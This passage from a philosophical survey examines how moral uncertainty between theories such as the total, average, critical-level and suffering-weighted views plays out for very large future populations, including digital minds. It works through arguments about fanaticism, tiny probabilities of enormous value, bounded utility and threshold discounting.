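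On the total view, playing safe is better than taking the risk by pNw − s. Doubling the future population, N, doubles pNw, so the stakes have no upper limit. On a person-affecting view, taking the risk is better by s, regardless of N.

On the average view, the average well-being of everyone who ever lives approaches w as N grows. The loss or gain from extinction therefore levels off at p times the gap between w and the average without the future people. If future people would be worse off than those who have lived so far, the average view favours taking the risk, but only by a limited amount. The same happens on variable value views once g is near its ceiling.

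Now suppose someone has credence c in the total view and 1 − c in a rival on which taking the risk is better, by at most B on a common scale. Playing safe has the higher expected value if

c(pNw − s) > (1 − c)B

which is the same as

N > [s + B(1 − c)/c] / (pw)

The right-hand side is finite for every credence above zero, so a large enough future always satisfies the condition. Lowering the credence or amplifying the rival theory only increases the population required. If everything matters a million times more on the rival view, B is a million times larger, and N has to be at most a million times larger. Once N has passed the threshold, making the future still larger cannot reverse the result.

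This is why Greaves and Ord don't need to know the exchange rate between the theories. They only need there to be one that stays the same as the population grows. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, calls this requirement a bigger concession than it may seem, because some rules for rescaling theories give every theory the same amount at stake in any choice between two options.

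The result reverses a common intuition about adding people who are worse off than average. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who proposed the two variable value views, thought such additions tend to improve a small population and worsen a large one. Suppose a population of n people has an average well-being of 10 and we can add one person at 5. On the total view, this adds 5 to the value. On the average view, it lowers the value by 5/(n + 1). If we compare these values directly, someone with credence 0.01 in the total view and 0.99 in the average view should add the person when 0.05 is more than 4.95/(n + 1), which is true when n is at least 99. If everything matters a billion times more on her version of the average view, she should still add the person once there are about 99 billion people, which is roughly how many have ever lived. Under the rule, adding the person is therefore better when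 the existing population is large and may be worse when it is small.

Mogensen points out that the same reasoning applies wherever someone is unsure whether to add up or average something good or bad. He is very uncertain which is right for the badness of inequality. In a large enough population, the additive view will determine the answer, even for someone who finds the averaging view more plausible. The additive view can also count in favour of extinction, because total inequality grows as more people live.

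### From a million years to digital minds

Whether overpowering happens in practice depends on the numbers. Greaves and Ord assume that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people per century, or 7 × 10¹³ future lives in total. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. As before, the total view and the person-affecting view agree on the value of a living person's well-being.

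The sacrifice is equivalent to losing 0.001 × 7 billion = 7 million lives. On the total view, it also saves 7 × 10¹³/100,000 = 700 million lives in expectation. The net gain is then 693 million lives, which is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view. Someone should therefore accept the sacrifice if her credence in the total view is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting view.

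The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of the future, including two of Newberry's figures for digital minds.

| Future lives | Total view's stakes, relative to the person-affecting view's | Credence needed in the total view, relative to the person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 × 10¹⁰ (four more centuries) | The total view also opposes the sacrifice | None is enough |
| 7 × 10¹³ (a million years) | 99 | About 1% |
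| 10¹⁸ (digital minds on Earth) | 1.4 million | About 7 in 10 million |
| 10³⁰ (digital minds in the Solar System) | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | About 7 in 10¹⁹ |

The first row uses Thorstad's constant risk of 20% per century, at which humanity can expect only four more centuries. The sacrifice then saves 280,000 lives in expectation but gives up the equivalent of 7 million, so both views reject it. The total view can overpower the other view only when it recommends the sacrifice.

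The ratios in the digital rows are calculated as if the minds will certainly exist, be conscious and be happy. If someone thinks there is only a 1% chance of all three, the third row's ratio falls from 1.4 million to about 14,000 (ignoring any biological lives). That is still far more than is needed for the total view to outweigh the person-affecting view for anyone who takes the total view at all seriously.

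Settling other planets produces an even larger imbalance than the extinction example, without any digital minds. Greaves and Ord imagine that humanity could settle 100,000 planets, about one in a million of those in the galaxy. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years and has a tenth of the Earth's population and half its quality of life. To start the process, people on Earth must accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. In centuries of life on Earth at its present quality, the settlements are worth 100,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 million, and the loss is 0.1. The stakes on the total view are therefore 100 million times as high.

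They add that any remotely reasonable credence in the total view would still be enough with only ten settlements, each lasting a thousand years. The ratio would then be about 49, so she would need a relative credence of about 2%. Most people who have thought about population ethics would probably give the total view at least that much, though a firm opponent might not.

### Averaging critical levels

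A view can avoid being overpowered only if its opposition to the total view's choice also grows without limit. In the extinction example, the case it gives for taking the risk would have to keep getting stronger as the threatened population grew. The reverse of the total view, on which happiness is bad and misery is good, would meet this condition, but nobody believes it. Critical-level views can meet it too, because on these views a population below the critical level makes the world worse in proportion to its size.

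When someone has credence in several critical-level views, they combine into one. Suppose she has credence 0.4 in the total view and 0.1 in a view with critical level α. Together they contribute

0.4 × wn + 0.1 × (w − α)n = 0.5 × (w − α/5)n

which is what a credence of 0.5 in a single view with critical level α/5 would contribute. The combined level is the average of the separate levels, weighted by her credence in each. Strictly speaking, this combined view is what overpowers the others in large populations.

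MacAskill and colleagues set aside views with a negative critical level as implausible, because they imply that it would be good to create some people whose lives are worse than nothing. The average critical level must therefore be above zero unless she is certain of the total view. Mogensen finds this result somewhat disturbing. He thinks the most plausible positive critical level would be so high that most lives fall well below it, and even partial credence in that level could make many ordinary lives count as bad additions.

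Greaves and Ord expect people in a long future to be well above any plausible average level, in which case little changes. That is a fair guess about prosperous humans, but each digital mind might have very little lifetime well-being. Suppose the critical level α is 1, the well-being of a happy human life, which makes the combined level 0.2. A population of 10¹⁸ digital minds, each with a lifetime well-being of 0.1, is then worth 10¹⁸ × (0.1 − 0.2) = −10¹⁷, while the total view alone would value it at +10¹⁷.

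Such minds could be happy at every moment. A program that feels as good as a happy person but runs for only a day has about a 30,000th of a human lifetime's well-being, which is below almost any positive critical level. On a critical-level view, though not on the total view, the value of a digital population could therefore depend on whether we count a thousand short runs of a program as a thousand lives or as one long one.

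### When the average view is sensitive to numbers

The average view may disagree with the total view less often than the simple examples suggest. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider the large background population of people and animals whose existence and welfare our choices don't affect. If Z individuals with average welfare z exist anyway, adding F people with average welfare f changes the overall average by

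F(f − z)/(Z + F)

When Z is much larger than F, this is close to F(f − z)/Z, which is proportional to F. The average view then ranks options the same way as a critical-level view with critical level z.

Suppose there are 10 billion people with welfare 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and add more people at 1.5. With no background population, the average view always favours raising the existing people, because no number of newcomers at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that past mammals are a background population equivalent to 2.3 × 10¹³ humans, even if we weight each mammal by its neurons and lifespan and assume they were all like mice. If the average welfare of these animals is about zero, the average view favours adding people once there are more than about 6.7 billion newcomers.

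Someone who accepts the average view could reply that we should average only over those whom our choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas answer that it is hard to see why anyone should want to improve the average in that part of the world if doing so makes the world as a whole worse. They also show that two people who share this theory and have the same information can end up working against each other merely because one acts later and so leaves out people the other counted.

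Even with a large background population, the total view still overpowers the average view, because the average moves by only a tiny amount. But the background makes the two views agree more often. If most animals have had lives close to neutral, a large and happy future is an improvement according to both. This effect is limited, because a background of 2.3 × 10¹³ is small next to 10¹⁸ digital minds, so in a future of that size the average levels off again.

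### Views that give suffering more weight

Greaves and Ord knew of no serious exception apart from critical-level views. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, argues that they overlooked views on which suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. To support these views, he describes a woman whose life is mostly pleasant but includes several weeks of extreme torture. Some people think it would have been better never to create her, even though her life contains more happiness than suffering.

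The stakes on these views grow with the population, as they do on the total view. Take a future with 10²⁴ units of happiness and half as many units of suffering. On the total view, it is worth 5 × 10²³. If happiness counts for only a tenth as much as suffering, it is worth 10²³ − 5 × 10²³ = −4 × 10²³. The two views disagree about whether a future is good or bad when it has between one and ten times as much happiness as suffering, and the disagreement grows with the size of the future.

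A low credence in such a view can change the sign of the total. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in the total view and 0.1 in a view on which suffering counts 100 times as much, and that happiness has the same value on both. Suffering then has an average weight of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9

A future with 10 units of happiness for every unit of suffering has an expected value of 10 − 10.9 = −0.9, even though she is 90% sure that it would be very good. Any credence above 1 in 11 in the suffering-weighted view would make the expected value negative. Population size doesn't affect the sign, so such a future with a thousand times as many minds would be a thousand times worse in expectation.

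The result depends on assuming that happiness has the same value on both views. If suffering has the same value on both instead, happiness must matter less on the second.

| What the two views agree on | Average weight of happiness | Average weight of suffering | Value of 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of happiness | 1 | 10.9 | −0.9 |
| The value of suffering | 0.901 | 1 | +8.01 |

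In the second row, a future needs only about 1.1 units of happiness per unit of suffering to be worth having. Rozendal thinks this way of averaging unfairly favours the total view, because with equal credence in each view, happiness would always keep at least half its weight, however little it counted on the other view. But he doesn't think the correct comparison is obvious.

Which row to use should depend on why someone holds the view. People moved by the torture case usually think torture is even worse than the total view implies, but their opinion of ordinary pleasure may not have changed. That supports using the first row. Someone who believes happiness is only the absence of suffering, and adds little by itself, would have reason to use the second.

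Suffering-weighted views deserve some credence. MacAskill and colleagues observe that relieving suffering matters more than increasing happiness on some plausible moral views and equally on others, but that no reasonable view holds that it matters less. Moral uncertainty can therefore only raise the weight of suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, holds that more academic philosophers support some asymmetry between suffering and happiness than support strict equality. The group has an interest in the answer, and even if it is right, the result depends more on the exact weight than on the number of supporters. With credence 0.1 in a weight of 10 instead of 100, the average weight is only 1.9, and the future with ten units of happiness per unit of suffering is clearly positive. But a credence of 0.001 in a weight of 10,000 adds about 10 to the average by itself, so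 the suffering-weighted view can outweigh the total view in the same way that the total view outweighs its rivals.

Many people drawn to person-affecting views also think it is bad to create miserable lives. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, develops theories on which we should not create people who would certainly have bad lives but need not create people who would certainly have good ones. The stakes on these theories grow with the number of bad lives, so the total view does not automatically outweigh them.

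Thomas applies four versions of the idea to a choice about the far future. Humanity will probably have a great future, but there is a small chance of extinction and an equally small chance of a drab future. The drab future would have just as many people as the great one, but their lives would be barely worth living on average, and some would be bad. The present generation can do nothing, make a sacrifice to remove the risk of extinction, or make the same sacrifice to turn the drab future into a great one. All four theories forbid doing nothing and permit improving the drab future. Two of them require improving it, and none requires preventing extinction. If someone divides her credence between the total view and one of these theories, both therefore give her a reason to improve the lives of future minds, but only the total view requires her to make sure that those minds exist.

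### The Effective Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population, however large and happy, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Giving the total view little credence doesn't avoid this conclusion under the expected choiceworthiness rule, because a large enough population will make up for the low credence.

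Suppose population A has 10 billion people with well-being 100, and everyone in population Z has well-being 0.01. Someone who is certain of the total view will prefer Z if it has more than 10¹⁴ people. Now suppose she has credence 0.01 in the total view and 0.99 in the average view, and that raising everyone in A by one unit is equally good on both views. A is then worth 10¹² on either view. Z is worth much less than A on the average view, but its expected value is higher once it has more than about 10¹⁶ people. Reducing her credence in the total view from 1 to 0.01 makes the required population only a hundred times larger. Newberry's figure for digital minds on Earth is a hundred times larger again.

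Greaves and Ord call this the Effective Repugnant Conclusion. Strictly, the rule implies only a weaker version, in which the people in Z have lives barely above the averaged critical level. For someone who gives most of the relevant credence to the total view, that level is close to zero, so the difference hardly matters. A higher level makes the conclusion less repugnant, but then adding many people with decent lives can make the world worse.

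Greaves and Ord offer a partial defence. On most rival views, A is only moderately better than Z, while on the total view a sufficiently large Z is enormously better than A. Someone who thinks Z is probably worse could therefore still choose it, just as people accept a probable small loss to avoid an unlikely disaster. This makes the effective version easier to believe than the original, though people who find the original repugnant will probably dislike both.

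The objection is also somewhat weaker because every alternative has serious problems. Budolfson and Spears note formal proofs that any theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must give up at least one very plausible principle. They also argue that theories of population ethics agree about public policy more often than people realise. The online essay *Getting on a different train* draws on a 1996 article by the economist Tyler Cowen, which treats the Repugnant Conclusion as an example of a problem for moral theories in general. If Cowen is right, rejecting the total view outright would not remove the problem.

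### Accepting the result or rejecting the rule

A low credence should not always be able to decide what we do. Greaves and Ord mention the idea that setting cats on fire for fun is sufficiently good. If someone is more than 99.9999% sure that this is extremely bad, the tiny remaining credence should not lead them to do it, however high the stakes would be. If a rule implies otherwise, that is a reason to reject it.

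They think the extinction and settlement examples are more like buying insurance. People insure their homes even though the chance of making a claim is well under 1%, and nobody thinks this is fanatical. The total view has many serious defenders, so an honest inquirer should probably give it and other critical-level views a credence of at least 1%. Its recommendations in these cases are also not repugnant, since most people already believe human extinction would be very bad.

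The comparison with insurance is convincing for the million-year future. It may seem less convincing for digital minds, where a relative credence of 7 in 10 million would decide the choice. But that figure is only the minimum, and someone whose credence in the total view is 0.2 isn't relying on a tiny moral probability. She may be relying on tiny factual probabilities, such as the 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk, but she would have the same problem if she were certain of the total view. Baker makes the related point that the expected choiceworthiness rule inherits its fanaticism from the expected value theory it is modelled on.

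Rozendal rejects the view that disagreements on this scale are too deep for arithmetic to settle. If an act is as bad as 10²³ deaths on one theory, and the alternative is as bad as 10²⁴ deaths on an equally credible theory, then calling the two options equal because both numbers are huge ignores 9 × 10²³ deaths. He suspects that the view comes from people's well-known inability to tell very large numbers apart. His argument seems right when the theories are comparable, but his own example of suffering and happiness shows that the answer can depend heavily on a comparison nobody knows how to make.

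The Effective Repugnant Conclusion is a stronger reason to doubt the rule, because it follows from any nonzero credence in the total view and many people find it repugnant. Greaves and Ord accept that the rule may need to change because of it. They would limit the change to extremely small probabilities of extremely high stakes, which would not affect the extinction example.

They also concede that someone could reasonably reject the whole approach because of overpowering. She would then need another way to choose, and would have to explain why moral and factual uncertainty are so different. Suppose she were certain of the total view and gave a 1% chance to humanity having a long future. If she would make the 0.1% sacrifice in that case, she needs a reason to refuse it when she is certain of the long future and has 1% credence in the total view. She could say that the total view and its rivals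 have no common scale, but that is an objection to comparing the theories, and it would apply even if their stakes were equal.

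## Whether tiny probabilities of enormous value should decide

Someone who is certain of the total view may still refuse to let a one-in-a-trillion chance decide what she does, which means she disagrees with using expected value to make decisions.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines "fanaticism" as the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Expected value theory implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, as on the total view, because the gamble has the higher expected value if V is greater than v/ε.

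The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, which comes from Nick Bostrom. A mugger promises a passer-by an astronomical amount of value if she hands over her wallet. Suppose the wallet is worth 100 units to her and she thinks there is one chance in 10²⁰ that he is telling the truth. Handing it over has the higher expected value if he promises more than 10²² units, and he can promise as much as he likes. She can resist the argument if her credence falls at least as fast as his promises grow, which seems a sensible way to treat muggers. But fanaticism concerns cases where the probability stays fixed while the prize grows, and this defence doesn't help there.

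Wilkinson's own example involves digital minds. A donor can either give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers could run infinitely many blissful lives. The chance that her donation makes this happen might be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Expected value theory still favours the research, and would even if the charity could save a billion people. It would also favour the research if the number of blissful lives were finite but large enough.

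### A chain of small trades

Many people find these verdicts absurd. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard they are to avoid. In its main example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps making offers, each multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

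| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | About 2 × 10⁻²² |

Every trade looks excellent, yet by accepting them all she gives up a certain year for almost certain death that night.

If she thinks the last ticket is better than the first, she accepts fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. If she refuses one of the trades however many years the devil adds, she is *timid*, because she passes up an unlimited gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability. Otherwise she must deny that "better than" is transitive and hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take giving it up more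 seriously.

Wilkinson uses the same kind of chain with lives saved, and it needs only two premises: transitivity, and the claim that there is some small proportional cut in probability that a large enough increase in value can always make up for. He admits that people might give up the second premise without much regret. In other arguments, he and Beckstead and Thomas try to show that timidity has implications that are harder to accept than the loss of that premise.

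### What timidity leads to

Suppose someone thinks that no prize at odds of one in a trillion is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Wilkinson asks how this person would compare a prize at the same odds with saving one life for certain. If they think a big enough prize would be better, then multiplying both payoffs by 1,000 reverses their ranking, although the choice has the same structure.

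She could say instead that no prize at odds of one in a trillion is better than even a tiny certain good. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as we like, where no prize at the lower probability is better than even a tiny prize at the higher one. So she would turn down an astronomical prize for a trivial one that was very slightly more likely.

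Timid views also make choices depend on remote events. Beckstead and Thomas imagine another galaxy that nobody here can affect and that has a probability p of containing n happy lives. One action here has a tiny chance q of creating n lives. A second has a chance p of creating N lives, where p is a trillion times q and N is a trillion times n. The second action seems obviously better. They then suppose that the second action would succeed only if the distant lives exist, and the first only if they don't.

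| Action | Total lives, counting the other galaxy |
|---|---|
| Tiny chance of n lives here | n with probability p + q |
| Much greater chance of N lives here | n + N with probability p |

The second action slightly lowers the chance of at least n total lives in exchange for a huge increase in the number of lives. A timid person must refuse some exchange of this form, so a galaxy that neither action affects must sometimes lead her to deny that the second action is better.

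Wilkinson's final argument concerns uncertainty about the past. It uses *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Hardly anyone rejects this principle. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that some long shot is no better than a certain good, however large its prize. If someone is unsure in the right way about how much value the past contained, with enough probability on very good and very bad pasts, then the long shot stochastically dominates the certain good once the value of the past is added to both.

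Suppose someone is uncertain about the ancient civilisation of the Indus Valley, and years of archaeology would remove that uncertainty. If adding a fixed amount of past value to both options doesn't change their ranking, she knows that whatever she dug up, she would conclude that the long shot is no better than the other option. Yet before she digs, she must prefer the long shot. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

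### Russell's objections

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither argument about remote events persuasive, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism or with stochastic dominance.

The galaxy argument relies on *separability*, the principle that if one gamble is better than another, it is still better when we add the same distant events, certain or uncertain, to both. Russell tests this with a lottery W, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the lottery creates 2ⁿ happy lives. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W but create one fewer life in each case, so W is better than either. Separability then implies that playing W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there. But an additional coin can link the outcomes of X and Y as follows.

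| | Extra coin heads, first heads on flip 1, 2, 3 … | Extra coin tails, first heads on flip 1, 2, 3 … |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 … | 2, 4, 8 … |
| X | 1, 1, 1 … | 3, 7, 15 … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 … | 1, 1, 1 … |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 … | 4, 8, 16 … |

X and Y each still have a probability of 1/2 of creating one life, 1/4 of creating three, and so on. Yet together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. So if only the number of happy lives matters, separability contradicts stochastic dominance.

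The archaeology argument relies on a *reflection* principle that you should not think A better than B if you know that you would not think so whatever you learned. Russell shows that fanatics violate it too. A fanatic can construct a gamble, similar to W, that she ranks above every one of its possible prizes. Suppose she has a ticket for one such gamble and can exchange it for a ticket to a separate gamble with slightly better prizes. She should exchange it. But whatever prize the new ticket wins, she will wish she had kept the old one once she learns the result.

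Weaker versions of both principles do support fanaticism. For instance, Russell proves that fanaticism follows from stochastic dominance and separability restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes, if improvements far away can always make up for losses nearby. But he sees no obvious reason to accept the restricted principle that wouldn't also support the unrestricted one, and he leaves open whether fanaticism is true. His objections considerably weaken the arguments about galaxies and archaeology. They don't affect the argument about the devil's trades, which needs neither separability nor reflection.

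The main evidence against fanaticism is how absurd it seems. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This is a good reason to distrust people when they treat 1% as zero. It is weaker evidence that they are wrong to treat 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ as zero, since doing so would almost never make a practical difference.

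### Putting a limit on value

The most direct way to stop tiny probabilities of enormous value from deciding what to do is to deny that value can grow without limit. If each additional good thing adds less, so that the total never passes some ceiling, then some chances are too small to justify a given sacrifice, however large the prize. People who think value is unlimited can get the same result by maximising expected *utility*, where utility rises with value but levels off.

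A ceiling on value can rank bets oddly even when the probabilities are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. On heads, the first gives a person 10¹⁰ years of happy life and the second gives her 10⁸⁰ years. On tails, the first gives her an hour of misery and the second gives her an hour and one second. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the first bet ranks higher, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

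Even with a ceiling on value, long shots can still decide what is best. In another of their cases, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but they can't rule out an unlikely conspiracy theory that earlier generations hid a horrible history. They can either help everyone alive a little if the records are accurate, or help a few people a little if the conspiracy theory is true. If the records are accurate, the world is already near the ceiling, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. It may therefore be better to try to help the few, even though the conspiracy theory is unlikely.

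Avoiding fanaticism about suffering also requires a lower bound on value. This implies that once the world contains enough misery, a billion more tortured minds make it hardly any worse. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to believe, because extra years of bad life don't seem to become less bad. Anyone worried about large-scale digital suffering will probably agree.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

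In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends a modern version, which he calls Nicolausian discounting. He points out that maximising expected value works well over a long enough run of decisions, but people live only once and don't make nearly enough decisions to expect an extreme long shot to succeed.

Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless agents, so even extremely unlikely gambles will eventually succeed. But if 10 billion people each took 1,000 independent gambles at the devil's final odds, the chance that even one of them would win would be only about two in a billion. Wilkinson thinks the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, but Monton could reasonably doubt that a donor should rely on them.

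The simplest threshold rule also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. Suppose someone is offered a 1/2 chance of ten years of happy life. That probability is far above any sensible threshold, but the years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Someone who ignored each of these would see no value in the offer. To avoid this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest ranking the outcomes from worst to best, disregarding the extreme ends except to break ties, and taking the expected value of the rest.

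Even the repaired rule gives strange results near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 probability of a large enough good can still outweigh any certain good, so the rule seems almost as fanatical as one without a threshold.

Baker lists three further objections. Yoaav Isaacs argues that threshold rules treat some terrible gambles as if they were certain small wins, so that someone who ignores a tiny chance of doom will accept it for a penny. Petra Kosonen argues that such rules either violate dominance reasoning, for example by ranking two options equally when one is sometimes better and never worse, or expose people to a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. Pietro Cibinel, in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*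 (2023), considers lotteries in which every outcome is improbable but none should be ignored. Defenders of a threshold need a way to tell these lotteries apart from the problematic ones, and Cibinel argues that any way of doing this either brings fanaticism back or makes preferences circular.

Isaacs's objection seems the most serious in practice. A person who accepts a small chance of disaster for a penny can keep accepting such chances until the total risk is large.

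### Caution about risk

Ordinary risk aversion doesn't avoid fanaticism. Suppose someone is risk-averse in the way economists usually model it, with utility equal to the square root of value. She then prefers a chance ε of V to a certain v if ε√V > √v, or equivalently if V > v/ε². Her risk aversion raises the prize that Pascal's mugger must promise, but some finite prize is still large enough to persuade her.

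The philosopher Lara Buchak models caution differently, by shrinking the probabilities of the better outcomes. If a cautious person squares them, a 50% chance of 10 units is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her instead of 5. A one-in-a-million chance then counts as one in a trillion, but a large enough prize still makes up for that. To rule out fanaticism, she would have to cap utility or reduce some probabilities to zero, and each of these other solutions has its own problems.

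Appealing to caution also backfires when the stakes are negative. Someone who refuses to accept a moderate harm to eliminate a tiny chance of vast suffering is gambling, so avoiding fanaticism about suffering requires an extreme willingness to take risks.

Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* offers a separate argument against risk aversion in moral choices. It treats each decision as part of a larger series and argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value throughout the series. This is persuasive for choices that resemble many others in size and probability, but it gives much less support to a bet that would need 10²² repetitions before a win became likely.

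### Whether the escapes work for moral uncertainty

MacAskill and colleagues are not very worried about fanaticism in moral theories. They expect whatever solution works best for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this. He starts with a simple case in which a person has credence 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one.

| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
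|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 5 | About 10 |
| Option B | 5 | 1,000,000 | About 15 |

The expected choiceworthiness rule favours B, although she is 99.999% sure that A is the better choice.

A bounded function reverses the result. Baker tries

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

where x is an option's choiceworthiness on a theory. The function is almost equal to x when x is small and levels off at 100. The fanatical theory's million becomes 100, which adds only 0.001 to B's expected utility. A then scores about 9.97 and B about 5.

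The same function goes wrong when both theories have high stakes. Suppose the person has credence 0.49 in a theory on which option A is worth 100,000 and B is worth nothing, and credence 0.51 in a theory on which B is worth 10,000 and A is worth nothing. She should surely choose A, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 49,000 against 5,100 for B. But the function reduces both large values to 100, so A scores 49 and B scores 51. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 100,000 gives the intuitive answer in both of Baker's cases, but the function favors B again if we multiply the stakes in the second case by a thousand.

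The total view sets no limit on choiceworthiness, so we can't avoid the problem by assuming that every moral theory has one built in. Baker endorses Monton's point that we can always imagine one more orphan who would benefit from a decision, and that her well-being matters as much as that of the orphans already counted. A person could prefer a theory with a limit, but she can't be certain that every theory without one is false, and any remaining credence lets a theory with high enough stakes decide the result.

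Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion without assuming any particular exchange rate between theories. Suppose each theory a person takes seriously ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does she. Suppose also that she prefers A to B whenever A is at least as good on every theory and better on one. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, her own utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

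u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

All the weights α are above zero, so if the theories agree that the prizes are good and one of the functions on the right has no upper limit, u has no upper limit either. Any credence in a fanatical theory therefore makes her own preferences fanatical. She can avoid this either by following her favourite theory, which means dropping the assumption about A and B, or by giving up expected utility.

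Some philosophers think we may instead ignore any possibility we know to be false, even if our credence in it is above zero. We presumably know that the mugger has no magical powers. Baker replies that we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe thought some acts absolutely forbidden, and it would be overconfident to claim to know they were wrong. Amplified theories, on which everything matters more, are even harder to exclude. They recommend the same acts as the originals for the same reasons, so the usual tests of a moral theory can't distinguish them. This is a convincing case that we don't know these theories to be false, though someone could still give extreme amplifications so little credence that they rarely affect decisions.

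### Uncertainty about the decision rule

Nobody can be certain that a bounded function is the right response to moral uncertainty, even if it is. Baker compares the two rules in his first case.

| | Expected choiceworthiness rule | Bounded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 9.97 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

There is no agreed way to choose when one is unsure which rule is right. If the person averaged over the rules, she would choose B if her credence in the expected choiceworthiness rule were above about 50%. If the fanatical theory's stakes were a billion instead of a million, B would be worth about 10,005 under the expected choiceworthiness rule and still about 5 under the bounded rule, so a credence of about 1 in 2,000 in the expected choiceworthiness rule would be enough. As the stakes rise, the credence she needs falls towards zero, so averaging over the rules brings back the problem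 that the bounded rule was meant to solve.

Baker sees one possible solution, which is to hold that everyone should follow the correct decision rule whatever their credences about it, but that credences about morality still matter. That would stop the problem from returning. But its defenders would have to explain why uncertainty about morality matters and uncertainty about decision rules doesn't, and they haven't yet done so.

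### Infinite value

If some theories involve infinite value, the expected choiceworthiness rule may give no answer. For instance, an absolute prohibition can naturally be read as making any violation infinitely wrong. For almost any option, a person will have a little credence in a theory on which it is infinitely good and a little in another on which it is infinitely bad. The option's expected value then contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this breaks the rule unless someone finds a solution.

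Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio propose using surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that behave more like ordinary numbers. For example, there is an infinite number ω for which ω + 1 is greater than ω, half of ω is less than ω, and ω − ω = 0. Expected values can then be defined again, and a 2% chance of an infinite good is better than a 1% chance. But Baker points out that any ordinary fraction of ω, even a trillionth, is greater than every finite number. A tiny credence in a theory with infinite stakes therefore still outweighs everything finite.

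A fanatic about finite value cannot treat infinity as a separate problem either. If a tiny chance of an enormous finite prize is better than a certain good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could use their resources to create a finite utopia, but if they were fanatics they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for infinite value, and keep looking as the evidence against it mounted. The practical difference may be smaller for people today, because helping civilisation survive and flourish is a plausible way to promote both kinds of value. Baker, however, thinks that someone who accepted fanaticism about moral theories would have to prioritise studying the theories with the highest stakes, which would lead her into comparative religion and mysticism.

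### Which arguments about the far future rest on tiny probabilities

According to an online *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and MacAskill count worries about fanaticism among the strongest objections to their view. They suggest, citing Wilkinson, that perhaps we should accept fanaticism on balance. They also answer that the probabilities may not be small enough for the objection to apply, at least when society as a whole is choosing.

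Their own figures support the second answer. Under their assumptions, spending $1 billion on AI safety work would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear seat belts to guard against much smaller risks on a single journey. The argument's weak point is the evidence for those assumptions, which would be just as weak if the probabilities were larger.

An individual donor has a much smaller effect. If results are proportional to spending, a $10,000 donation has a one in ten billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. But an outcome can be likely even if the donation barely changes its probability. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a long future and the donation raises it to 50.00000001%. The long future is about 50% likely with or without the donation, so someone who disregards only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes has no reason to ignore it. The repaired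 threshold rule then favours the donation, as expected value does.

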